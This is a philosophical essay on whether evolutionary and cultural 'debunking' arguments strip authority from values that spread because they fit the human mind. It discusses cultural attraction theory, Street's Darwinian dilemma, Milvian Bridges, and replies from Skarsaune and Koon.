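# Debunking arguments against the authority of values that spread because they fit the human mind

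## How values spread by fitting the mind, and what debunking means

A debunking argument is an argument that the causes of a belief or value weaken or remove its claim on us. Philosophers have aimed such arguments at religion, color, mathematics, time and much else. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds that they all move from a premise about what does or does not explain certain mental states to a negative assessment of how well supported those states are. When the target is a value, the explanation has usually come from biological evolution, but it can also come from culture. Some values may be widespread because they are easy for people to notice, remember, feel strongly about and pass on, which raises the question of whether spreading for these reasons gives a value any authority.

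Many people believe that they owe more to their own family than to strangers. They may believe this because they have recognized that it is correct. But humans may also have an evolved tendency to favor their kin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that this tendency helped shape "family first" norms, which now inform people's judgments. If so, family loyalty is a cognitively favored value, meaning that it spread largely because it fits common features of human cognition and emotion. Such a value need not be innate, since people may learn it entirely from one another and still learn it more easily than its rivals.

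### Cultural attraction

Cultural attraction theory is the account of culture that bears most directly on such values. It grew out of the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work from the 1980s on. Epidemiologists explain an epidemic by adding up many small events within and between people, and Sperber proposed to explain stories, rituals and beliefs the same way. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) sets out the theory's definitions.

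In a cultural chain, something in one person's mind (a belief, a memory, an intention) causes something public (a remark, a tool, a gesture), which causes something in another person's mind, and so on. Folktales spread this way and so, presumably, do moral rules. At most links people don't copy exactly, but drop parts, fill gaps and rebuild the rest from what they already know. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student who reconstructs a word by spelling it correctly in their notes when the lecturer has misspelled it.

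When many people change what they hear in the same direction, their versions come to resemble one another, even though nobody is trying to copy faithfully. Such loose copying would scatter ideas only if the changes were random. Claidière and colleagues illustrate this with color words. When a child learns "red" from samples, her visual system makes one shade stand out, and she shifts the center of the word's meaning toward it rather than settling on the first sample or the average of them all. Other children have much the same visual system and make much the same shift, so the meaning of "red" stays stable within a language and is similar across many languages. The meanings of "crimson" and "indigo" vary much more because no shade stands out in this way for those words.

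Cultural attraction is the probabilistic favoring of some types of cultural item over others as people reconstruct and pass them on. A factor of attraction is a cause, in the mind or in the environment, that biases how the items change. The nearly universal preference for direct eye contact is a psychological factor, while the plants that grow in a district are an ecological factor in its medicine. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) point out in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that readers often overlook ecological factors and treat attraction as purely psychological. The distinction matters for values, since one that spread because a state enforced it or scribes wrote it down may be as common as family loyalty without being cognitively favored at all.

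An attractor is a type of item whose frequency is relatively high and stable as an effect of attraction. It does not itself attract anything, though the word suggests a magnet. Scott-Phillips and colleagues compare it to life expectancy, which summarizes many individual lives but has no effect on any of them. In the case of "Little Red Riding Hood", the attractor is the type around which the tellings cluster, not any single telling, and that type does not influence anyone. Calling something an attractor therefore describes a pattern without explaining it, and the explanation has to come from the factors of attraction.

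One explanation offered after the fact concerns opposition to genetically modified food. Many people oppose it as a health risk, though there is no scientific evidence of one. The proposed factor is an intuitive biology that credits each living thing with a fixed essence and a purpose. A prediction is more convincing. For example, people find a direct gaze more arresting than an averted one, so portraits should drift toward sitters who look at the viewer where no custom dictates the pose. Olivier Morin examined two traditions where such customs had relaxed, Renaissance Europe and Joseon Korea, and found the drift in both, though it was gradual and not overwhelming. Researchers have also looked for such effects in rules of etiquette, which are closer to values than portraits are.

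Calling a value an attractor therefore only repeats that it is common and stable, which doesn't help the debunker. The debunker has to name a factor and give some reason to think that it made the value common and stable.

An invented example, meant only as an illustration, shows what such a factor can do. Let a number from 0 to 10 stand for how strongly a person holds that family comes first. At each retelling the expected strength moves 20 percent of the way toward 7, perhaps because a demand of about that strength is the easiest to feel and remember. If x(n) is the expected strength after n retellings, then

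x(n + 1) = x(n) + 0.2 × (7 − x(n)).

Each step leaves 80 percent of the remaining distance to 7, so after ten steps about 11 percent of the original distance is left.

| Retellings | Chain that began at 0 | Chain that began at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 7.3 |

The two chains start at opposite ends of the scale and end about one point apart, with no contact between them. If we replace 7 with 3, the same process brings them to about 2.7 and 3.8 after ten retellings. The rule doesn't determine whether 7 is the right strength. We would have to look outside the rule to learn whether the point people drift toward has anything to do with the correct answer.

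Real attraction is probabilistic, so individual retellings can move away from the favored point, and a population can have several attractors at once. Claidière and colleagues model the word "data" in an English-speaking community with two pronunciations, roughly "dar-ta" and "day-ta". In their made-up figures, the two pronunciations are equally good at reproducing themselves, but people who hear "dar-ta" often switch to "day-ta", which fits English sounds better, and people seldom switch the other way. Both survive, with "day-ta" ending up at 86 percent and "dar-ta" at 14 percent. In another of their models, each of two variants makes the other less common. The variant that happens to become more common then tends to replace the other, so the outcome depends on history as well as on the properties of the variants. They also note that the same type may be an attractor in one population and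 not in another.

### Content, context and the word "bias"

Cultural evolution researchers usually sort the influences on which ideas people adopt into two groups. A content bias is a tendency to adopt or retain an idea because of the idea itself. A context bias is a tendency to adopt an idea because of who holds it or how many people do. The standard examples of context bias are copying a prestigious neighbor and going along with the majority.

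The toy chain shows why the difference matters. Its pull toward 7 is a content bias, and the longer the chain runs, the less its starting point matters. Suppose instead that the members of a community adopt the average of what they all hold. A community whose members start at 2 and 4 in equal numbers settles at 3, and one that starts at 8 and 10 settles at 9. Averaging produces agreement within each community, but the number they agree on depends on where they started. Claidière and colleagues make the general point that averaging, or copying the same few people, can keep a culture stable without favoring one content over another.

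*Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, a review, cites recent research suggesting that content biases are at least as important as context biases in the selection and faithful transmission of cultural traits. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016), who works within cultural attraction theory, doubts that distinguishing content from context biases is always the best way to capture how culture and cognition interact. This doubt seems partly right, since a person may trust a speaker partly because of what the speaker says. The distinction is still useful for thinking about debunking, because the complaint against a cognitively favored value is that people hold it because it suits their minds. A value that spread because a conqueror or a celebrity held it would call for a different complaint.

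Neither kind of bias is necessarily a mistake. *Cultural Evolution*, an encyclopedia entry (Mesoudi, 2024), explains that the field uses "bias" in the statistical sense of "nonrandom", with no negative connotation. The student who corrects the lecturer's spelling is biased in this sense, and her bias leads her to the right answer. The intuitive biology behind fears of modified food is also a bias in this sense, but it leads people to a belief without evidence. People can also apply context biases selectively. Experiments described in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory work on cultural evolution, found that participants followed prestigious models only when prestige was a reliable cue of success and they had no direct information about who was succeeding. So the fact that a bias spread a value does not show, without further argument, that the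 value is mistaken, or even that we have no reason to trust it.

Researchers also disagree about how much of culture is explained by attraction. The main alternative is that people preserve cultural traits fairly faithfully and keep the ones that perform well. Mesoudi thinks that attraction is likely to explain regularities across cultures, such as those in color terms, and that faithful preservation and selection produce the open-ended accumulation of knowledge and technique. Researchers still dispute how the two processes interact, and in which domains. Either process could explain the spread of values, and most well-studied cases of attraction are not values.

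### The form of a debunking argument

The idea that a belief's origin can discredit it has a poor reputation, partly for good reason. Dismissing a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. If that were true, it would not by itself count against what Marx wrote, and a critic would still have to find a flaw in his reasons.

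Yet origins do sometimes matter. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief is unjustified, because there is no connection between the coin and the truth. Kahane calls a process that does not track the truth "off track", and most of his examples are far from random. A doting mother believes that whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so if he did the very opposite. On Kahane's account, a person who learns that such a process produced a belief can no longer hold it with justification. The argument has two premises:

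> *Causal premise.* Process X explains why a person believes that p.
>
> *Epistemic premise.* X does not track the truth about p.
>
> *Conclusion.* The person's belief that p is unjustified.

For a cognitively favored value, X is the process by which the value's fit with the mind made it common. The causal premise is that people hold the value because of this fit, and the epistemic premise is that the fit has nothing to do with whether the value is correct.

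Kahane holds that the causal premise is true only if the off-track process behind a belief left no room for anything that would have tracked the truth. The premise fails if a person came to a belief for a bad reason, then looked for good reasons, found them, and now believes because of them. An off-track influence somewhere in a belief's history is not enough, because every belief has one. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a more gifted musician, but this is no objection to relativity.

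Both conditions pose problems for an argument from cultural attraction. A cognitively favored value owes its spread to the mind "in large part", but not entirely. The Stanford entry makes a related point about moral beliefs that everyone shares. People everywhere, from a young age, seem to distinguish harming someone from merely breaking a convention (though some experiments cast doubt on how consistently they do so). This may be partly because of evolved psychology and partly because intelligent people recognize a real difference. Kahane suggests that when off-track influences only partly explain a belief, it is reasonable to consider the belief proportionally less justified, which is a much weaker conclusion than the one above.

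The other difficulty is that cultural attraction theory explains why a value is common in a population, whereas the causal premise concerns why a particular person holds it. Suppose that family loyalty became common because it is easy to feel. A woman who grew up with it, doubted it, considered the objections and kept it may now hold it for reasons of her own. The debunker can reply that her reasons ultimately rest on intuitions with the same origin. This reply has some force, because arguments about value often end in intuition, and Kahane thinks that debunking arguments make the most difference there. But the debunker has to argue that her reasons rest on such intuitions, because this does not follow from the history of the population.

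The epistemic premise, that a process fails to track the truth about value, presupposes that there is such a truth. Kahane argues that debunking arguments about value therefore presuppose what he calls objectivism. This amounts to value realism, the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, likewise identifies realism as the typical target of the evolutionary arguments, and the philosopher Sharon Street has used this point to pose a dilemma for realists. Someone who thinks that values depend on human attitudes has less reason to worry that human attitudes produced them.

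Even when both premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Ip (2020), in *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, explains this with a common distinction in epistemology between evidence that rebuts a belief and evidence that undercuts it. Chris has lived all her life on an island where every dog is black, and believes that all dogs are black. A sailor then arrives with a white dog, which rebuts her belief because it is evidence that the belief is false. Lucas sees a table that looks red and believes that it is red. He then learns that a red light is shining on it. This undercuts his belief, because the table would look red under that light whatever its color. He has lost his reason for thinking the table is red, but he has no evidence that it is some other color, and it may well be red.

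Debunking arguments undercut the evidence for a value. If family loyalty would have felt compelling whether or not it was correct, then its feeling compelling is no longer good evidence that it is correct. It does not follow that family loyalty is a mistake, or that we should treat everyone alike. Kahane allows that debunking one view can make its opposite more credible by comparison. But it does not establish the opposite, which may have a debunking explanation of its own.

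Ip recognizes another kind of defeat, in which the believer learns that something went wrong in how the belief was formed, as Lucas would if he found out he had taken a hallucinogenic pill. Ip argues that evolutionary debunking supplies defeaters of this kind too. For values that spread by attraction, the red light seems the closer comparison. A mind can be working properly when it finds a value easy to feel and remember, but it would find the value easy whether or not the value was correct.

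### Three senses of authority

Whether a value is widespread is an empirical question, distinct from the normative question of whether anyone ought to live by it. The Stanford entry cautions that no simple step leads from the scientific explanation of morality to conclusions about what morality requires. A widespread value might have normative authority, meaning a claim to guide us, in any of three senses.

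A value has authority in the evidential sense if its success is evidence that it is correct. People who appeal to what everyone has always believed often have something like this in mind, as do philosophers who treat a strong and common intuition as a reason to accept what it supports. Family loyalty would have this kind of authority if the fact that so many people feel it were evidence that we owe more to our families.

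A value can also have authority because people would endorse it. Philosophers disagree about how far to idealize these people, for example by imagining them better informed, more consistent or less hurried. Family loyalty has authority in this sense if people who had thought it through and knew its full history would still choose to live by it. This kind of authority doesn't require any facts about value that are independent of people's attitudes.

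A value can also have authority as a default, which stands until someone gives reasons to depart from it. Suppose a reformer proposes that parents should do no more for their own children than for anyone else's. If family loyalty is the default, the reformer has to argue for the change, and parents who carry on as before do not have to defend themselves. A default does not have to be correct, or even probably correct. People may need a shared starting point, and an imperfect one may be enough.

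The debunking argument above bears directly only on evidential authority, because only that kind of authority depends on whether the process that spread a value tracked an independent truth. If the premises hold, the value's popularity no longer counts in its favor. The same history undermines authority based on endorsement only if learning it would lead people to withdraw their endorsement, and people differ in what they can learn about the origins of their attachments without giving them up. The argument's effect on authority in the default sense is less clear. One could argue that a starting point never needed evidence and so loses nothing without it, or that a value that is common only because it is easy to remember has no better claim to be the starting point than a rival that is harder to remember.

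## The Darwinian dilemma extended to culturally successful values

Global debunking arguments challenge all of our values at once, whereas someone who decides that family loyalty has no evidence behind it can give it up and keep their other values. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) presents one of the best-known global arguments, a dilemma for value realism. The dilemma concerns natural selection, but Street ends by claiming that other causes could replace natural selection in the argument, so a debunker can try to apply the argument to cultural attraction too.

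### Natural selection's indirect influence

Street starts from judgments that people make in nearly every society. People think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return good treatment, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. She then imagines creatures with the reverse judgments, who think that they owe more to strangers than to their own children, or that someone's kindness is a reason to hurt that person. Such creatures would have left few descendants. If most people made the reversed judgments, that would be powerful evidence that selection had little influence on our values. Instead, we find the judgments we would expect selection to favor. Chimpanzees also seem to have some of the same inclinations, for example to help another chimpanzee that has groomed them or shared food.

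Street holds that our ancestors inherited what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective, wordless tendencies to experience something as called for. A bird may feel a simple pull of this kind toward feeding its chicks. The ability to put such a pull into words and question it came much later. Selection therefore shaped the tendencies directly and our judgments only indirectly. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends much more on culture and upbringing than on genes, and people can notice a tendency in themselves and disown it. Street's argument requires only that our considered judgments would have differed, in loosely corresponding ways, if our basic tendencies had been very different. If humans had evolved more like lions, for instance, men would often feel called upon to kill offspring that were not theirs, and women would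 feel little inclination to hold it against them.

Street offers this evolutionary history as informed speculation, and her conclusion depends on something like it being true. Like cultural attraction, it explains the values of populations, not of particular people. Selection's indirect influence on values leaves an obvious role for culture, since something has to turn a nonverbal evaluative tendency into a rule that people state and teach.

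### The realist's two options

A realist has to say whether selection's influence on our values was related to evaluative truth. If it was unrelated, selection was a distorting influence, and Street compares relying on it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Because the number of possible value judgments is vast, most of ours are off track unless we were extraordinarily lucky. Reflection could correct them if it were independent of selection, but Street replies that we can only test value judgments against other value judgments with the same origin.

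Street finds this skeptical result far-fetched and treats it as a reason to reject realism. A determined realist could instead accept the result and give up confidence in the values. The choice matters little to the debunker, who needs only the conditional claim that if realism is true and selection had nothing to do with the truth, our values are probably mistaken.

If the realist says that there is a relation, the obvious proposal is what Street calls the tracking account. Ancestors who could tell what they had reason to do fared better than those who couldn't, so selection favored the ability to grasp evaluative truths. As a scientific hypothesis, this has to compete with others, including Street's adaptive link account, on which value judgments helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses. A reflex links a hot surface to pulling the hand away, and a Venus flytrap's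 mechanism links an insect's arrival to snapping shut. Similarly, the judgment that one favor deserves another links being helped to helping in return. People who made that judgment gained from the resulting cooperation, whether or not the judgment was true.

Street thinks that the adaptive link account is clearly better. It is simpler, because it explains the same facts without mentioning evaluative truths, and it explains more clearly why the judgments were advantageous. An animal that detects a predator can avoid being eaten, but most animals would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and they would use energy on the organs needed to do it. So realists can't just say that grasping truths is useful. Many of them think that evaluative truths are not natural facts and cause nothing, so they need to explain how detecting such truths could have helped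 anybody survive.

The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People tend to think that outsiders deserve less than members of their own group. On the adaptive link account, people with this tendency gave most of their help to relatives and to people likely to return it. The tracking account implies that the tendency arose because outsiders really do deserve less, which many people now deny. The tracking account also explains little about why some judgments are never made. No one thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, and the only explanation the tracking account provides is that this judgment is false.

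Simplicity is perhaps the weakest of these considerations, since a realist already believes in evaluative truths on other grounds. But the realist still has to explain what role those truths played in the history of our species, and that history seems complete without them. Artiga (2015), however, argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), the kind of realism that T. M. Scanlon defends needs no tracking relation and so avoids Street's dilemma, but it faces another version of it.

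### From natural selection to any cause

In her conclusion Street says that the dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian. An analogous dilemma would arise from any causal influence on our values that meets two conditions:

The influence is extensive enough that a realist who regards it as distorting ends up a skeptic. If the realist instead offers an account on which the influence tracks evaluative truth, a scientifically better explanation is available, whatever that account is.

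Explanations by cultural attraction seem well suited to meet the condition of better explanation, because they appeal to memory, attention, emotion and the environment without mentioning evaluative truths. Extent is harder to establish, because researchers dispute how many of our values attraction has shaped and how deeply.

The strongest global argument combines attraction with other processes. Suppose that natural selection supplied the basic tendencies, that attraction turned some of them into rules, and that prestige, conformity and conquest spread other rules. If the best explanation of each process leaves out evaluative truth, then together these explanations leave nothing for evaluative truth to explain. Street comes close to saying this when she writes that the existence of any good scientific explanation of our evaluative judgments is a problem for the realist.

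Widening the argument this way makes it more powerful but less specific. It now applies equally to a value that spread because a king imposed it and to one that spread because people find it easy to feel, so it gives us no reason to trust cognitively favored values less than any others.

### A purity norm

An invented case shows how Street's conditions apply to a single value. Suppose that the members of some society think it wrong to share food with anyone who has handled a corpse, until a rite has cleansed that person. Suppose also that disgust made this norm common. Corpses disgust people, and the feeling extends to whoever has touched one, so a rule against eating with such a person is easy to notice, remember, feel strongly about and pass on. People who hear a milder version of the rule tend to make it stricter when they repeat it. Whether any real purity norm has this history is an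 empirical question, but we can ask a realist who accepts the imagined norm whether the influence of disgust had anything to do with the norm's being correct.

If the realist says that it did not, then the norm's popularity stops counting in its favor. We can put this in terms of odds, where the odds that a norm is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is not:

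odds after learning that the norm is common = odds before × P(common if correct) / P(common if incorrect).

If disgust would have made the norm common whether or not it was correct, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gave the norm a 30 percent chance of being correct before learning that it was common should still give it 30 percent. If correctness instead helped a little, so that a correct norm of this kind had a 60 percent chance of becoming common and an incorrect one had a 50 percent chance, the 30 percent would rise only to about 34 percent.

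The formula also shows a gap in Street's reasoning. Undercutting a judgment only leaves it as probable as it was before we considered its popularity. To conclude that most of our judgments are probably false, Street has to add that each started with a low probability because there were so many alternatives. That low starting probability is less obvious for a single norm. We could count the purity norm as one of a hundred possible rules about handling the dead, or as one of two answers to whether sharing the meal is wrong, and the two counts suggest very different starting probabilities.

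Realists can also deny any relation to the truth more easily here than in Street's original argument, because they would have to accept skepticism only about a rule against eating with people who handle the dead, rather than about nearly all values. Many would say that disgust had distorted this judgment and would remain realists. The purity norm therefore fails the condition of extent, and a dilemma built on it alone does not threaten realism. It does threaten the norm, because realists who answer this way have granted what the debunker wanted to show.

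The realist could instead say that disgust's influence was related to the truth. On a tracking account, people came to hold the norm because sharing the meal really is wrong and they were able to tell. But the explanation from disgust shows how the norm passes from one person to the next without assuming that sharing the meal is wrong, whereas a tracking account would have to explain how the wrongness of a meal makes a rule about it easier to remember or repeat. The explanation from disgust also predicts that rules about corpses, rot and bodily waste will spread more easily than equally strict rules about pebbles.

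The realist's best reply is probably that disgust at corpses may be a response to a real danger, since corpses can carry infection, and that it is plausibly wrong to expose other people to infection without good reason. Street agrees that humans evolved to track dangers. We cannot explain why it was advantageous to form beliefs about predators and fires without saying that there were predators and fires. But in this case, people would have tracked the fact that contact with corpses can make them ill. It is a further judgment that they ought not to expose one another to illness, and the realist still has to explain how they tracked whether that judgment is true.

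Some realists hold that evaluative facts are natural facts of some kind, so a fact about infection could itself be a fact about wrongness. Street replies that we would have to rely on our existing value judgments to work out which natural facts are evaluative, so the dilemma returns for those judgments. The norm also fits the danger badly, since it forbids the meal even when the corpse carried no infection and permits it after the rite even if the rite involves no washing. In such cases, disgust rather than the danger explains what people believe.

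A realist might also say that our grasp of evaluative truth is a byproduct of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. Street answers that a specialized ability to detect independent truths is about as likely to arise by accident as a fully formed eye. If it did not arise by accident, the ability behind it must already have involved some grasp of evaluative truth, and the realist must return to the tracking account. The purity norm may well be a byproduct, if disgust evolved to protect people from contamination and then extended to dinner guests. But an ability to detect contamination gives us no reason to expect an ability to detect wrongness.

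### The Milvian Bridge

The tracking account was an attempt to link the truth of our value judgments with their success. In 2013, Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins called this kind of link a Milvian Bridge, in work that Launonen and Visala quote in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*. A Milvian Bridge connects the truth of a class of beliefs to their evolutionary success in a way that makes it reasonable to trust them. The name refers to the Battle of the Milvian Bridge, which the emperor Constantine won in 312 and credited to his new Christian faith.

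Griffiths and Wilkins think that evolution puts all beliefs under suspicion until we can find a bridge between their truth and our ancestors' survival. Everyday beliefs about one's surroundings have such a bridge, because people who correctly believed that a predator was near were more likely to survive. Scientific beliefs didn't help our distant ancestors survive, but they have an indirect bridge, because scientists support them with data and arguments that we can check using the same everyday faculties. Griffiths and Wilkins find no bridge, direct or indirect, for religious or moral beliefs. Their view is close to Street's on tracking, but adds that we can have indirect grounds for trusting a belief. In the purity case, the belief that corpses can cause illness could have a bridge, but the belief that it is wrong to share the meal has none.

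In 2020, Taylor Davis applied the argument to cultural rather than genetic evolution. He thought earlier debunkers had relied too heavily on content biases that make religious ideas appealing. Such biases may help explain why people can easily think about gods, but not why they devote themselves to some gods and reject others. Davis gave more weight to conformity and prestige, and to the theory that belief in watchful, punishing gods spread because it helped large groups of strangers cooperate. On this theory, groups that cooperated well outcompeted their rivals, whether or not their gods existed. Scientific theories, by contrast, succeed by producing accurate predictions, which they could not do reliably if they were badly wrong.

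To support this contrast, Davis pointed out that schools in India and the United States both teach that the earth goes around the sun, but belief in karma is much more common in India and Christian belief is much more common in the United States. Christianity became popular in the Philippines after Spanish colonization, rather than arising there independently. He concluded that most religious believers are unjustified because they inherited their beliefs from a cultural process that selected for cooperation.

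Davis's version is closer to what a debunker of cognitively favored values needs, since it concerns whether cultural success, rather than reproductive success, depends on truth. But carrying it over from religion to values raises problems. If belief in a watchful god makes people honest, that is no evidence that a god is watching. If a norm of honesty spread because it helps people cooperate, however, a realist can say that helping people cooperate is part of what makes honesty good. This would give some connection between the norm's spread and its truth, although it relies on the judgment that cooperation is good, which a global debunker will also question. The same reply would not help the purity norm, which by stipulation spread because of disgust.

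The other problem is that Davis treats agreement across cultures as a sign that a process is sensitive to truth. Because people everywhere have similar minds, we would expect to find cognitively favored values in many cultures even if no such process were at work. A norm favored by disgust, for example, could pass his test without any truth-sensitive process behind it.

Launonen and Visala defend religious belief against Davis. They build on an earlier paper by Jonathan Jong and Visala, which made a point similar to Kahane's, that good evidence can justify a belief regardless of what first produced it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that caught its own tail, and experiments later confirmed the structure.

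Launonen and Visala object that Davis compares the science of experts with the religion of ordinary people. Ordinary people's scientific beliefs also vary, and some American college students in one study blamed "bad blood" for illnesses such as diabetes. Expert theologians disagree, but so do historians and philosophers, and the main purpose of history is not to predict anything. Launonen and Visala place academic fields on a continuum of sensitivity to truth, with the natural sciences near the top and ethics, philosophy and theology near the bottom. They also argue that experts can pass justification on to other people. A person can be justified in believing in evolution without understanding the evidence if they have good reason to trust the people who do, and Launonen and Visala think an ordinary Christian can rely on theologians in the same way.

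On this reply, a value could acquire an indirect bridge after it had spread. Suppose that people who had thought hard about family loyalty tested it against the best objections, and that ordinary people would have changed their minds if it had failed. Ordinary people's loyalty would then no longer rest only on how easy it is to feel. The purity norm is less likely to acquire such a bridge, because its recognized experts are probably priests, who are experts on what the rule requires rather than on whether it is correct.

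Even family loyalty faces a difficulty that scientific beliefs do not. Scientists ultimately check their beliefs against perception and everyday beliefs, which already have a bridge linking their success to their truth. We check moral beliefs at least partly against other value judgments, and whether those have such a bridge is the question at issue. Launonen and Visala concede that their case will be less convincing to readers who doubt that fields such as ethics track the truth, and global debunkers are among those readers.

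### Skarsaune's argument by cases

Street claims that a realist who asserts a relation between selection and evaluative truth has to describe it as tracking. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune describes a different kind of relation. It involves the claim, which he calls P, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels them. He argues that the realist is safe from Street's dilemma whether P is true or false.

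Suppose that pleasure is usually good. Individuals who enjoyed nourishing food, sex and the welfare of their children pursued these things with more energy and left more descendants, so these pleasures became widespread. People also tend to value what they enjoy, so the things they came to value in this way are usually good, because they are pleasant. By making food pleasant, evolution made it good and also led people to value it. Our ancestors did not have to detect any prior truth about its value. Skarsaune calls this match between what people value and what is good a pre-established harmony.

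If P is instead false, then we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, that army cooks have a reason to make the food taste good, and many similar things. Realism would then imply that many of our value judgments are false. Skarsaune argues that this is no objection to realism, because if P is false, many of those judgments are in fact false.

Street anticipated that realists would appeal to pain. She argues that if a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it to be bad, then its badness depends on an attitude, which is not what a realist wants. If pain does not require this attitude, then a creature might enjoy its pain, and it would be implausible to insist that the pain was still bad for it. Skarsaune replies that Street conflates several mental states, including disliking a sensation, wanting it to stop and believing that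 it is bad. He cites Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit as realists who never claimed that value is independent of our likes and dislikes, and he proposes to define realism as the view that value is independent of our beliefs and judgments. This seems a fair account of Nagel and Parfit's position, but the realism he defends is weaker than the one Street attacked, which required value to be independent of all our evaluative attitudes.

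The harmony applies only to the values that pleasure and pain produced. Skarsaune argues that other inherited tendencies are weaker, since people manage to reject them. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, for example, and Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism. Whether or not this is true of biological evolution, a rule can also spread through culture without relying on pleasure, simply because it is vivid or easy to recall.

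Disgust is unpleasant, so the harmony applies to some extent to the purity norm. If unpleasant feelings are usually bad for those who have them, then people who feel disgust at sharing the meal have some reason to avoid it. But under the norm, sharing the meal is wrong for everybody, including people who feel no disgust. We should also count the unpleasant feelings of the person who has to eat alone, and the argument may then weigh against the norm. The harmony supports family loyalty better, because many people take great pleasure in their children's welfare. This supports the claim that caring for one's children is good, but it does not show that parents owe more to their children than to strangers.

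### Evidence of our own unreliability

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, defends the debunkers and argues that the dispute depends on how we should respond to evidence that we are unreliable. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it concerns our ability to judge a subject rather than the subject itself. Koon relies on calibrationism, the view that if we have good reason to think one of our ways of forming beliefs is unreliable, we are no longer justified in keeping the beliefs it produced.

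The person must also estimate their own reliability from independent evidence, which is evidence they have no reason to think they are misjudging. A woman who learns that a drug has impaired her mathematical reasoning can't use her mathematical intuitions to show that her reasoning is fine, but she can use what she knows about drugs.

In Koon's version of the debunking argument, natural selection shaped our moral instincts mainly to help our ancestors cooperate, not to give them true moral beliefs. If realism is true, the independent evidence suggests that our moral beliefs are unreliable, unless we can confirm them with another faculty that is not open to the same doubt. Koon argues that we have no such faculty, so if realism is true, we have lost our justification for our moral beliefs.

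Koon thinks that Skarsaune's reply breaks the rule about independent evidence. Pleasure seems good to us, which is why we find it plausible that it is good, but this is just the kind of judgment whose reliability is in doubt. Skarsaune could answer that he never assumed that pleasure is good, since he argued from both possibilities. That is true, but the two possibilities have very different consequences for our values. To be confident that our values are mostly correct, a realist has to think that pleasure is probably good, and Koon's rule does not allow the realist to rely on intuition for this. The disagreement is therefore about whether we can keep believing that pain is bad after learning where the belief came from.

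Vavova objects that the rule makes the debunker's task impossible. If we set aside every assumption about morality, she argues, we have nothing to compare our moral beliefs with, so we can't tell whether they are likely to be mistaken. Koon answers with counterexamples. A child hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she is a reliable judge of where such fields are. He says no, and she now has good reason to distrust her judgments about them, although she has no idea what they are. In another, a man learns that all his beliefs about these fields came from a microchip that swindlers implanted in his brain. He can see that he should suspend judgment about the fields without knowing anything about them.

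These examples seem to be counterexamples to the general principle that we can never discover that we are unreliable about a subject without knowing something about it. It is harder to say whether they settle the moral case. The man with the microchip loses nothing he needs when he suspends judgment about resonance fields, but a person who suspended judgment about all values would have to give up the belief that agony is bad for the one who suffers it. The difficulty of giving up this belief is a reason to look again at any rule that would require us to do so, though it does not show that the belief is true. Some epistemologists also reject the rule about independent evidence on other grounds.

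Several philosophers have also objected that debunking arguments undermine themselves. The arguments rely on principles about when beliefs are justified, and our confidence in those principles presumably has an evolutionary explanation too. Koon replies that scientists know much less about how such principles evolved, and adds an example in which this ignorance makes no difference. Eric learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all his normative reasoning, including his reasoning about justification. He can't trust the principle that tells him to doubt his recent moral conclusions, but it would be odd for him to keep the conclusions for that reason. He should suspend judgment about both the principle and the conclusions. If this is right, the objection does not show that we can keep our moral beliefs, though it suggests that a realist who accepts the debunking argument may have to give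 up more than morality.

Koon also separates two ways a belief's origin can discredit it. The origin may be deviant, meaning that the process behind the belief had a function far removed from truth, or random, meaning that small changes would have led to quite different beliefs. Koon thinks our moral instincts have both defects, and uses chimpanzees and bonobos to show how much can depend on small differences. The two species share 99.6 percent of their genes, but chimpanzees are far more violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham explains this by arguing that chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos evolved on the other side of the Congo River, where there were no gorillas.

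Cognitively favored values fit this scheme imperfectly. At the level of culture they are far from random, because chains of retelling that start far apart converge. Chance enters earlier, in whatever gave human disgust its triggers. The fit between disgust and the purity norm may also be a side effect with no function. In Koon's example of this kind, the man's beliefs about resonance fields are an accidental result of a chip that the surgeons installed only to monitor him. He has no more reason to trust these beliefs than if someone had meant to deceive him, and the same seems true of a norm that became common as a side effect of disgust.

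### Which authority the argument attacks

If the argument succeeds, it removes evidential authority in the realist sense, so the fact that a value is widespread is no evidence that it is correct independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

The restriction to realism matters because Street herself accepts a constructivist view, on which evaluative truth depends on our attitudes. On that view, the causes that shaped our attitudes also helped determine what is true about value, so those causes did not need to track anything. The argument does not directly apply to the other two senses of authority. A realist who has some other reason to think it wrong to share the meal can still offer that reason, but can't cite the village's agreement as further support.

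## Debunking some favored values and sparing others

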